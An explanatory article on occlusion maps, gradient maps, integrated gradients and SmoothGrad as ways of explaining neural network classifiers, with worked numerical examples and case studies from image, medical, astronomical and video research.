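# Occlusion maps and other sensitivity explanations of neural networks: how they are made and what they show about network function

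## What a sensitivity explanation is and what it can be asked to explain

A sensitivity explanation describes how a neural network's output changes when its input is changed. For networks that classify images, it is usually a picture laid over the original, bright where a change affected the output a lot and dark where it had little effect. The best-known kind is the occlusion map, which shows how much covering each region of an image changes the network's score. Researchers use such maps to check, for example, whether a classifier depends on the object in a photograph or on its surroundings.

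In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested their network on a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. They covered one part of the picture after another with a grey square and recorded the probability that the network gave to the label "pomeranian". For most positions of the square, "pomeranian" remained the most probable label. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". A map of these drops is brightest at the head. The map shows that covering the head lowers the probability of "pomeranian" for this image, but it doesn't establish that the network has learned what a Pomeranian's head looks like.

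### The network as a function

Seen from outside, a trained network is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* as input and returns scores. In Zeiler and Fergus's case, *x* was a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and *f* returned one score for each of 1,000 classes. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. When only one class is of interest, *f*(*x*) stands for its score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class.

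Scores come in two versions. The network first computes a logit for each class, a raw number that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. An operation called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the logits of the *n* classes, the probability of class *c* is

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)),

so every probability lies between 0 and 1 and together they add up to 1. Suppose there are only three classes, and the dog photograph gets a logit of 6 for "pomeranian", 4 for "tennis ball" and 1 for "keyboard". Softmax turns these into about 88%, 12% and under 1%. Now suppose some change to the picture raises the "tennis ball" logit to 6 and leaves the other two alone. The probability of "pomeranian" falls to just under 50%, although the evidence for a Pomeranian, as the logit measures it, has not moved at all. A map of the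 probability and a map of the logit can therefore look different for the same photograph, and a caption that mentions only "the score" leaves out something the viewer needs.

The network *f* is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear step, which in this network replaces every negative value with zero. Anyone with the file can print every weight, so one might reasonably expect to find the explanation there.

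In a sense, the network's file already contains the explanation, but in a form that nobody can read. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network alone has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels across three colours, which makes 14,112 weights, and in a later layer a single unit adds up 9,216 inputs. A training procedure, not a programmer, set these weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the error on 1.3 million labelled photographs, so no line in the file holds the rule for Pomeranians. A weight also has no fixed meaning that one could look up. If its unit outputs zero for one photograph, the weight contributes nothing there, but it may matter a great deal for the next. Samek and colleagues add that some units respond to only a few inputs while others respond to many, and every prediction combines both kinds. Philosophers call systems like this opaque. Zednik (2019) uses the word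 for systems when it is hard to know why they do what they do or how they work, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of a network are enough to make it opaque.

### Hiding a region and nudging a pixel

Sensitivity methods change a network's input, record the output and draw the difference, without examining the weights. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen names for the resulting pictures, including sensitivity map, saliency map and pixel attribution map. It sorts the methods into two families by how they change the input.

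One family of sensitivity explanations hides parts of the input. To make an occlusion map, we cover each region of an image in turn and subtract the network's new score from its original score. Covering a region changes the image a lot. For example, a grey square over a dog's head makes a picture that a camera would not produce.

The other family is based on very small changes to the image. A gradient map gives each pixel the slope of the score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if the pixel became very slightly brighter. The slopes for all pixels can be calculated from the network's equations, without altering the photograph. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that the slopes for a car-detecting network show what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes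 it a car.

The gradient map and the occlusion map of the same dog photograph can differ without either being wrong. The gradient describes how the score responds to very small changes to *x*, while the grey square changes the input by a large amount. If small changes to the head barely affect the score but covering it lowers the score sharply, the head will be dim in the gradient map and bright in the occlusion map.

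### Where the idea comes from

Zeiler and Fergus called their experiment "a sensitivity analysis of the classifier output", and the term was already old. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among the uncertainties in its inputs. It is used on models of chemical reactions, nuclear waste stores and epidemics. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) proposes 1905 as a starting date, when the statistician Karl Pearson introduced a measure of association for variables that are not linearly related. The timeline continues through Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s to the 1990s, when the mathematician Ilya Sobol' found a way to split the variance of an output into shares due to single inputs and to combinations of inputs.

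That field has argued for decades about the difference between local and global analysis, which matters here as well. A local analysis makes small changes around one reference point, usually to one input at a time. A global analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole range. As *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains, the choice makes no difference for a linear model, because the slope with respect to each input is the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model the slope can change from point to point, so a local result may not hold elsewhere. The same review could confirm that the model was linear in only 8% of cases, and over half of the papers included clearly nonlinear models. Local methods are still the norm, however. Tarantola and colleagues searched the literature and found that global methods accounted for roughly a fifth of it.

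Writers on neural networks have borrowed the words "local" and "global" and changed their meanings slightly. A local explanation is about one input, such as a single photograph, and a global explanation is about the network's behaviour over a range of inputs. An occlusion map is local in this sense, even though covering a dog's entire head is a large change to the input.

*Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Schönhof, Werner and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea's application to learning machines to the 1960s, when researchers first studied how disturbing the inputs or weights of such systems led to misclassification. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans, eight from each of eight people, to predict how fast a person's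 eyes were moving. They defined the saliency of a point in the brain as the change in the network's error when that point is missing from the input, and the largest bright cluster on the resulting map fell on the visual cortex. Because they measured the error over all 64 scans, this early saliency map was global in the modern sense, and a viewer who knows only today's single-photograph heatmaps could easily misread it as explaining a single scan.

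People also compare occlusion with lesion studies in neuroscience. If a patient can no longer recognise faces after damage to one part of the brain, that part was presumably necessary for recognising faces. The logic is similar, but occlusion changes the network's input rather than the network itself, so covering the dog's head is more like holding a card in front of part of a healthy person's view. Ablation is closer to a lesion, because a researcher deletes part of the network and measures how much worse it performs. Zeiler and Fergus did that too, with whole layers. In both lesion and occlusion studies, a loss after removal is evidence that something was needed, but it does not show what that thing was doing.

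### Three claims that one map can suggest

Someone who looks at the bright head on the dog photograph may come away with any of these beliefs:

1. In this photograph, the "pomeranian" score depended on the head.
2. The network usually depends on heads when it labels dogs.
3. The network works by finding the head and recognising it as a Pomeranian's.

They are separate claims, though they sound like one claim made with increasing confidence. Even a large amount of evidence for one can provide no support for the next.

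The experiment directly tests only the claim about this photograph. Covering the head with a grey square lowered the score, though a different filling might have produced a different drop. Even with that caveat, this is the right type of evidence for the claim. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, use the term causal validity to mean that the highlighted feature really does influence the prediction.

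We need more photographs to learn what the network usually depends on. The dog in this one faces the camera. The network has to label a dog seen from behind using something else, and the map of the first picture doesn't show what that is. *Salience Maps*, by the research group Bau Lab, lists this as a drawback of plain occlusion, along with the hundreds of runs of the network that a single map can take. A global method can have the opposite limitation. One such method searches for the input that maximizes a class score, for example an ideal Pomeranian, but Samek and colleagues point out that this prototype is of little use for finding out which features counted in a particular picture.

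The claim about how the network works is different in kind, and more photographs will not by themselves get anyone there. Two networks could return identical scores for every possible image and still compute them by different steps, much as two people can reach the same product by long multiplication and with a table of logarithms. Every occlusion map and every gradient map of those two networks would be the same, because both kinds of map depend on *f* and on nothing else. Montavon and colleagues are explicit that their tutorial is after what they call a functional understanding, a description of the black box's behaviour, and that they leave its inner workings aside. (The vocabulary is unlucky. "Network function", in the sense of the procedure a network has learned and the parts that carry it out, belongs on the side that they set aside.)

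Another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car with writing on it, illustrates the separation. In the network's top layer of image filters, the filter with the strongest response was responding to the writing, yet the score for the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. The occlusion map alone would not have revealed the response to the writing, and a viewer who saw only the filter's response would have thought the score was most sensitive to the writing.

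This matters in current practice, above all in medicine. Innani and colleagues survey more than a hundred studies of networks that analyse microscope slides, and count occlusion and related random-mask methods among the field's five families of methods. They assess an explanation as an artefact in its own right and do not assume that it reveals the model's true internal reasoning.

A stroke study from Zurich shows how easily the interpretation of sensitivity maps can shift from one claim to another. In *Explainability in multimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the brain scans of 407 patients to predict whether a patient would be living independently three months later. They hid one block of each scan at a time, recorded the change in the probability of the predicted outcome, and averaged the maps over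 patients. Each map applies only to one patient, but the average is evidence about what the network usually depends on, at least for people like these. For patients with a poor predicted outcome, the average map was bright in the frontal lobes. A second method, based on gradients inside the network, gave similar results.

The researchers then trained a second network on the clinical records as well as the scans, and the frontal regions disappeared from the maps. Frontal regions change with age, and age strongly predicts recovery, so they conclude that the scan-only network had picked up age-related patterns, which became redundant once age was available as a number. This is plausible, and comparing two networks gives it more support than a single map could, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. The second network also received the severity of the stroke, the patient's independence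 beforehand and other risk factors, any of which could have replaced the information from the frontal regions. With so much clinical information available, the scan could also add little. On the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinical records alone scored 0.809, and adding the scan raised this to 0.812.

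## Making an occlusion map step by step

The stroke maps from Zurich and the map of the Pomeranian come from the same short procedure, which needs nothing from the network except its output. For one image *x*, it goes like this:

1. Choose a class and a score *f* for it, either the logit or the probability. Run the network on the untouched image and write down *f*(*x*).
2. Choose a patch size, something to fill the patch with, and a stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves from one position to the next.
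3. Place the patch in the top left corner, run the network on the altered image and write down the new score.
4. Move the patch by one stride and run the network again, going from left to right and top to bottom until the patch has crossed the whole image.
5. For each position *i*, calculate *R*_i = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with patch *i* replaced).
6. Draw the values as a grid of colours and lay it over the image.

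A positive *R* means that the score fell when the patch hid the region, so the region's content had been raising the score. A negative *R* means that the score rose. For example, hiding the tennis ball in the Pomeranian photograph could raise the probability of "pomeranian" by removing evidence for a rival label, which would give the ball a negative value. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because the region may be irrelevant or another region may supply the same evidence.

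MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, subtracts the probability after occlusion from the original, as in step 5, so high values mark the regions that supported the prediction. Zeiler and Fergus instead coloured each position with the probability that remained, so low values mark the important regions. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reminds readers of such maps that the colour at a region stands for the result with that region covered. A viewer who misses this will mistake the important regions for unimportant ones.

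If the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap. With a 32-pixel patch and a 16-pixel stride, four patches cover a pixel in the middle of the image. Captum's *Occlusion*, a function in a library for explaining networks, gives each pixel the average of the differences from all the patches that covered it. If those four patches produced drops of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the pixel gets a 1, which hides the large drop. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*, the equivalent function in MATLAB, computes one value per patch position and can enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. The interpolation produces fine shading without adding any measurements.

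The edges and spacing also need care. In Captum, the last patch in a row may extend past the border and hide less of the image than the others, which may explain a weak response there. In XAITK-Saliency, another explanation toolkit, the *SlidingWindow* method uses a window that is 50 pixels wide by default and moves 20 pixels at a time. Because 20 does not divide 50, some pixels fall under more windows than others, and adding up the results without averaging would give those pixels more weight. A stride larger than the patch leaves strips that no patch covers.

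### Zeiler and Fergus's experiments

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a picture or relied on the surrounding context. They used three test photographs, correctly labelled "Pomeranian", "car wheel" and "Afghan hound". For every position of the grey square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in one feature map of the fifth layer. A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter produces across the image, and they chose the map with the strongest response to the uncovered photograph. They did not report the square's size or stride for this experiment.

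In all three photographs, the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the object. For the car, the score depended on the wheel, as expected, because the correct label was "car wheel". The top label changed to "racer", "cab" or "police van" when the square was in some positions. The third photograph contained several objects. The feature map it activated most strongly responded to faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps, not only the strongest.

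The prediction was also least stable for the Afghan hound. As the square moved, nine other labels ranked first at some point, among them "Irish setter", "mortarboard", "fur coat" and "ice lolly". The colour scale for this map stops at 0.25, while those of the other two run to 0.7 and 0.9, so the same shade of blue stands for a different probability in each map. The network was therefore never confident about this picture, which probably explains why a small change was enough to put another label first. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* treats the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the case needs further investigation, which is a sensible use of an occlusion map. Zeiler and Fergus concluded more broadly that the model localises objects and does not just use the context of the scene, but the maps support this only for the three photographs.

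The recordings of feature-map activity were used to check another kind of visualization. Zeiler and Fergus had developed a method for projecting a feature map's activity back onto the image to show the pattern that had triggered it. If the projection was right, covering that pattern should reduce the activity, and it did so strongly.

The 2013 version of the paper contains a separate experiment on dog faces, which the version published in 2014 leaves out. Nobody had built a rule into the network for matching the left eye of one dog with the left eye of another, and Zeiler and Fergus asked whether it had come to do something like this anyway. They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph *i*, they subtracted the list of feature values after covering from the list before covering, which gives a list of changes *ε*_i.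 They kept only the sign of each change and compared the photographs in pairs:

Δ = Σ_{i≠j} *H*(sign(*ε*_i), sign(*ε*_j)).

*H* is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. A low Δ means that covering the part changed the features in a consistent way from dog to dog. The experiment measured Δ for two layers of the network, and included trials with random parts of the dogs covered for comparison.

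| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5 the eyes score well below the random parts. The nose also scores lower, but its range overlaps with that of the random parts. In layer 7 the differences nearly disappear. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes "some degree of correspondence" and suggest that the upper layers may serve to distinguish breeds. But position could explain part of the result. Features in layer 5 still belong to particular places in the image, and the left eyes in five frontal portraits are probably in similar places. Covering them would then change the same features in every photograph, while covering random patches would change different ones, even if the network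 did not match eyes with eyes.

### Logit or probability

Suppose a network has only two classes, and a photograph of a dog on grass gets a logit of 8 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". Hiding the dog's head lowers the dog logit to 5. Hiding the grass leaves the dog logit at 8 but raises the cat logit to 5.

| Hidden region | Dog logit | Cat logit | Dog probability | *R* from probability | *R* from dog logit |
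|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.998 | | |
| Head | 5 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 3 |
| Grass | 8 | 5 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0 |

With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and covering either the head or the grass shrinks that gap from 6 to 3. The two regions therefore get the same colour in the probability map, although the head was evidence for a dog and the grass was evidence against a cat. In a map of the dog logit, the head is bright and the grass is blank. A map of the cat logit would show the grass at −3.

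The logit is not always the better score. If hiding the sky lowered both logits by 3, the probability of "dog" would stay at 0.998, but the sky would look as important as the head in the map of the dog logit. That would mislead someone who wants to know why the network answered "dog" and not "cat". Probabilities, however, barely change while the network is confident. The first loss of 3 from the dog logit lowers the probability by 0.045. A second loss of 3 would make the two logits equal and lower the probability by ten times as much.

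Some occlusion maps are calculated from class probabilities and others from logits. Zeiler and Fergus and the Zurich stroke researchers used probabilities, as does MATLAB's function when it explains a classifier. *Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for the Python library Xplique, gives the formula with the logit. By default, however, the software uses whatever number the model returns for the class, so a model that ends in a softmax layer produces a probability map. Captum also uses the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the logit. They argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs along with the heatmap.

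### Patch size, stride and cost

The patch size and stride determine the number of network runs for a given image. On a square image *W* pixels wide, a patch of width *k* with stride *s* has (*W* − *k*)/*s* + 1 positions along each side, if the steps fit exactly. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 16 has 13 positions per side, which makes 169 runs. An 8-pixel patch with a stride of 4 has 55 per side, which makes 3,025. Each map also takes one run on the untouched image. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, and Captum's default stride of 1 would require 37,249 for the 32-pixel patch. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, says that one would ideally have a mask position for every pixel, which would take 50,176 runs for a 224-pixel image. Most tools can pass many altered images through the network at once, which saves time but doesn't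 reduce the computation.

Using a smaller patch and more runs does not necessarily make a better map. Suppose a single row of pixels has one important feature, 20 pixels wide, and the score drops by 4 whenever the patch covers at least half of it. An 8-pixel patch never covers that much, so the map is blank. A 20-pixel patch causes the drop whenever its centre is on the feature, so if we colour the centre of each patch, the bright stretch is 20 pixels long. A 60-pixel patch causes the drop over a range of 60 pixels, so the feature looks three times as wide as it is. Averaging over overlapping patches, as Captum does, spreads the bright stretch further. With a stride of 1, the values reach 4 at the middle of the feature and fall to zero 60 pixels from the middle on either side.

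A large patch can hide neighbouring features together. If it covers both a car's wheel and the writing on its door, the score will drop when either one matters, and the map can't show which. A small patch leaves most of the wheel visible, so the score may barely change even if the wheel matters.

The tools' default patch sizes differ widely. Xplique uses a patch 3 pixels wide, XAITK-Saliency uses 50, and MATLAB uses a fifth of the image's width, or 45 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph. Two people using the defaults in different tools could get quite different maps from the same network and picture. A simple precaution is to draw the map at several patch sizes and be suspicious of any bright spot that appears at only one of them.

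### Masks shaped to a hypothesis

The mask doesn't have to be square. Bau Lab lists the arbitrary choice of mask among the method's drawbacks, and some researchers instead hide superpixels, irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Researchers with a specific hypothesis about what the network uses can shape the mask to fit it.

In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) covered parts of each image with rings instead of small squares. A gravitational lens is a massive galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy, which then appears as arcs or a ring around the nearer one. The radius of this ring is called the Einstein radius. Jacobs and colleagues expected a network that had learned to find lenses to depend on the light in the ring. A small square would cover only a piece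 of an arc and leave the rest in view.

Jacobs and colleagues tested two networks trained on the same simulated lenses but different non-lenses. Network A's non-lenses were all elliptical galaxies, while Network B's were random objects from the sky, including spiral galaxies and stars. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, centred on the candidate galaxy, and each pixel spanned 0.263 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They set a thin ring of pixels to zero, varied its radius from 0 to 50 pixels, and averaged the score for the correct class over the test images.

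The scores of lenses fell the most, to about 75%, when the ring began 1.3 arcseconds from the centre, a typical Einstein radius for lenses in this survey. Rings between 0.5 and 1.7 arcseconds lowered the scores by more than 10%. (The paper gives the width of the ring as 5 pixels in one place and 3 in another. The hidden zone it reports, from 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds, fits a width of 3.) The networks probably aren't just checking for light at one fixed distance from the centre, because in another test, on 10,723 simulated lenses with Einstein radii from 1.0 to 2.7 arcseconds, the scores hardly changed with the radius.

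They also covered the centre with a growing disc. Network A's mean score for lenses was still 0.85 when the disc reached 0.9 arcseconds, but fell to 0.12 at 2 arcseconds. Most of the loss came between these two sizes, where the rings also had the greatest effect. Jacobs and colleagues infer from these results that about 85% of the information the network uses lies within 1 arcsecond of the centre, but the results seem to show the reverse, because hiding almost all of that area lowered the score by about 15%.

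For images without a lens, neither rings nor discs changed the score. This would be expected if the networks classify an image as a non-lens when it has no arcs, since hiding part of an image cannot add an arc. Occlusion detects evidence by removing it, so it cannot detect evidence that consists of something being absent. An occlusion map for the class "non-lens" would therefore be blank, even if the network had used the entire image to rule out a lens.

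### 3D scans and video

For a brain scan, the patch becomes a block and the formula stays the same. Herzog and colleagues used scans of 128 by 128 by 28 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Their block measured 18 by 18 by 4 voxels, about 14% of the scan in each direction, and moved in steps of 10, 10 and 3 voxels, which gives 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296 positions. They averaged the maps of five networks trained for the same task, so one patient's map took 6,480 runs on occluded scans and five on the intact scan. To show the map on paper, they averaged it from the top of the head to the bottom, so the picture doesn't show how high in the brain a region lies. In the end they preferred their gradient-based method, partly because it needed less computation.

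In video, where the third dimension is time, a fixed block works poorly. If a diver crosses the picture, the block hides the diver in some frames and empty air in others. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) make the patch follow the motion in the video. They place a grid of points on the first frame and put a rectangle around each. Then they shift each point from frame to frame according to the optical flow, an estimate of how every part of the picture is moving, until the clip ends or the point leaves the frame. Each rectangle traces a bent tube through the video, and the network runs once with each tube hidden. Because one object usually fills several tubes, they also hide each tube together with the three that move most like it.

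To compare the methods, they used clips in which annotators had drawn boxes around the people, and counted how often the brightest point of the map fell on or near a box. For one network, this happened 52% of the time with fixed blocks and 68% with moving masks. For another, the figures were 60% and 75%. However, the fixed blocks also lasted for only half of the clip, so the gap may not be due to movement alone. The test also assumes that the network recognises an action by the person, so an accurate map would fail if the network identified diving by the water.

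Following the motion need not make the method slower. Making a map for a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, took 0.73 seconds with points 8 pixels apart (196 masks) and 2.5 seconds with points 4 pixels apart (784 masks). It took 4.8 seconds with fixed blocks, at the settings Uchiyama and colleagues chose for them. The team reduced the 0.73 seconds to 0.30 by estimating each new score from the slope of the score at the original video instead of running the network for each mask. This estimate assumes that hiding a region changes the input only slightly, which is doubtful when the region contains the diver.

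## Measuring sensitivity with gradients instead of patches

The slopes that speed up the video method can also serve as a map of their own, the gradient map. For a score *f* and an image *x*, its value at pixel *i* is the partial derivative

*M*_i = ∂*f*/∂*x*_i,

or the slope of the score when only that pixel changes. If the slope is 3 and the pixel brightens by 0.01, the score rises by about 0.03.

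Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to a large image classifier, using the logit as the score. They started from a linear model, where each pixel has a fixed weight whose size shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is approximately linear very close to a given photograph, and there the slopes serve as the weights. A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three, so their maps show where the score is sensitive but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower it.

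They also used the maps to find objects. They took the colours of the 5% of pixels with the steepest slopes as a sample of the object, used a segmentation program to find the rest of it, and drew a box around the result. In a public competition, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes. The slopes evidently carry some information about where the object is, though the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

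### Why one backward pass is enough

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, finds the slopes for all the colour values in a single pass from the output back to the input. Measuring them by changing one value at a time and running the network again would take 150,528 runs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, one hidden unit *h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*), and the score 3*h*. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the forward run gives *h* = 3 and a score of 9. The backward pass starts at the score, which changes by 3 for each unit of change in *h*. Since *h* changes by 2 per unit of *a* and by −1 per unit of *b*, the slopes for the inputs are 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × (−1) = −3. Both calculations reuse the 3, just as the calculations for thousands of pixels in a real network reuse the slopes of the later layers. The pass adds up the contributions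 from all the routes between a pixel and the score.

A gradient map takes no more computation than a few forward runs, while an occlusion map takes hundreds or thousands of runs. The gradient method also doesn't require choosing a patch size, stride or filling. However, unlike occlusion, it requires access to the network's weights for backpropagation.

### Slope and removal

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the two measurements with the example of an investor. Her capital in ten years will be *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts she puts into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so she should put her next dollar into the second. If she has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, her capital will be $115,000.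 Removing the first investment would reduce that by $105,000, and removing the second would reduce it by $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which does not fit the total.) The slopes and the losses rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a "local" attribution and the losses a "global" one. They are using these words in yet another sense, since both attributions describe a single input.

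For images, the difference matters most where something covers the object. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A gradient map can be bright on the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and probably raise the score. A viewer who reads the map as a picture of the evidence will wrongly conclude that the flowers are evidence for a rooster. Covering the flowers with a grey square would probably lower the "rooster" score only slightly.

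The two measurements are closely related, however. Ancona and colleagues show that the drop from setting one input to zero is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*_i = 0) = *x*_i × (average slope as *x*_i goes from 0 to its actual value).

The gradient map uses the slope at the original input, while occlusion averages the slope along the whole path between the occluded input and the original. In a linear model the slope is the same throughout, so multiplying it by the input gives the exact drop in output. In a nonlinear model, the slope at the original input can be misleading in two ways.

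The gradient can be too small to reflect how much the score depends on an input. Let *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1), so that the score rises with *x* up to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, yet setting *x* to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it means the input has already had its full effect, so small changes to it make no difference. A dog's head could be dim in a gradient map because it gives the network more than enough evidence.

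Softmax saturates too, but with two classes it does less harm to the map. When the logits are 8 and 2, the gradient of the probability with respect to each pixel is about 0.25% of the gradient of the gap between the logits. Because this factor is the same for every pixel, rescaling the colours restores the map. Saturation inside the network can dim one region and leave another bright, which rescaling can't correct.

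The slope can also be too large. Let *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), a straight line with a tiny, rapid ripple. At *x* = 1 the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000), or about 6.6. Multiplying the slope by the input predicts that setting *x* to 0 will lower the output by about 6.6, but the output falls by only about 1.01. At *x* = 1.001 the slope is about −2.9, although the output has barely changed.

These examples suggest that occlusion is better for testing whether a classifier depends on the dog's head, because it directly measures the effect of removing it. The gradient is better for finding which slight changes would alter the answer, which is what people need to construct adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network fail. The gradient also describes the network's behaviour at the real photograph rather than at a copy with a grey patch over part of it.

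### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation by adding up slopes on the way to the image. We choose a reference input *x*′, often a black image, and move in a straight line from *x*′ to *x*, changing all the pixels together. Each pixel's value is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

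*IG*_i = (*x*_i − *x*′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*_i (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*.

For min(*x*, 1) at *x* = 2 with reference 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the values assigned to all the pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral.

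With a single input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same number. With several inputs they can differ, because occlusion removes one input while the others stay in place. If *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each input ½.

Completeness also connects the method to ordinary patches. Suppose the reference is the Pomeranian photograph with a grey square over the head. Only the pixels under the square differ from the original, so only they can get a nonzero value, and their values add up to exactly the drop *R* that an occlusion map would show for that square. The reference has the same role as the filling of the patch, and the result depends on it just as much. For example, with a black reference, a black pixel always gets zero.

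Ancona and colleagues compared single-pixel occlusion with integrated gradients on an image of a handwritten zero. They deleted pixels one at a time, in the order each map ranked them. Following the occlusion ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They attribute this to pixels that matter little alone but a lot together, which occlusion misses because it removes each pixel on its own.

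Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms that integrated gradients is unique among methods of its kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that do establish its uniqueness. Sarpong and Commey observe that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance.

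### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A typical gradient map is a scatter of bright dots, denser around the object but with many in places that seem irrelevant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that the slope fluctuates over tiny distances, as in the ripple example. They added a very small amount of random noise to one photograph in steps and tracked the slopes for a single pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the slopes changed substantially.

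The network's construction makes this plausible. A unit that outputs max(0, *z*) has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the slope of the score can jump whenever a small change to the image switches a unit, and a deep network has many units. Samek and colleagues show the effect with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

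SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ_k *M*(*x* + *ε*_k),

where each *ε*_k is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*. On the network they used, Inception v3, a *σ* of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values looked best. Beyond 50 copies, the maps hardly changed.

Averaging helps with the ripple. With a *σ* of 0.01, the expected average slope at *x* = 1 is almost exactly 1, the slope of the underlying line, though an average of only 50 copies would typically still be off by about 1. Averaging does not help with saturation. For min(*x*, 1) at *x* = 2 with a *σ* of 0.2, a copy would have to fall five standard deviations below 2 to reach the sloping part, so the average stays at 0.

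### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. They looked at 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad gave more coherent pictures than raw gradients or integrated gradients. They admit that there is no ground truth to compare the maps with, and that the scattered dots could be a faithful picture of what the network relies on. Looks can also come from the display. Some methods multiply the slopes by the pixel values, which makes the map sharper, but an edge in the result may simply be an edge in the photograph. (Randomising the network's weights and checking whether the map changes is one way to catch this.)

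SmoothGrad's cleaner map estimates the gradient of a blurred version of *f*, not of *f* itself, because the average of the slopes over noisy copies is the slope of the average score over those copies. The blurred function also depends on how the network treats grainy pictures. It may well be the better function to study if we want to know about broad trends around the photograph, but only the raw gradient correctly shows what an imperceptible change would do.

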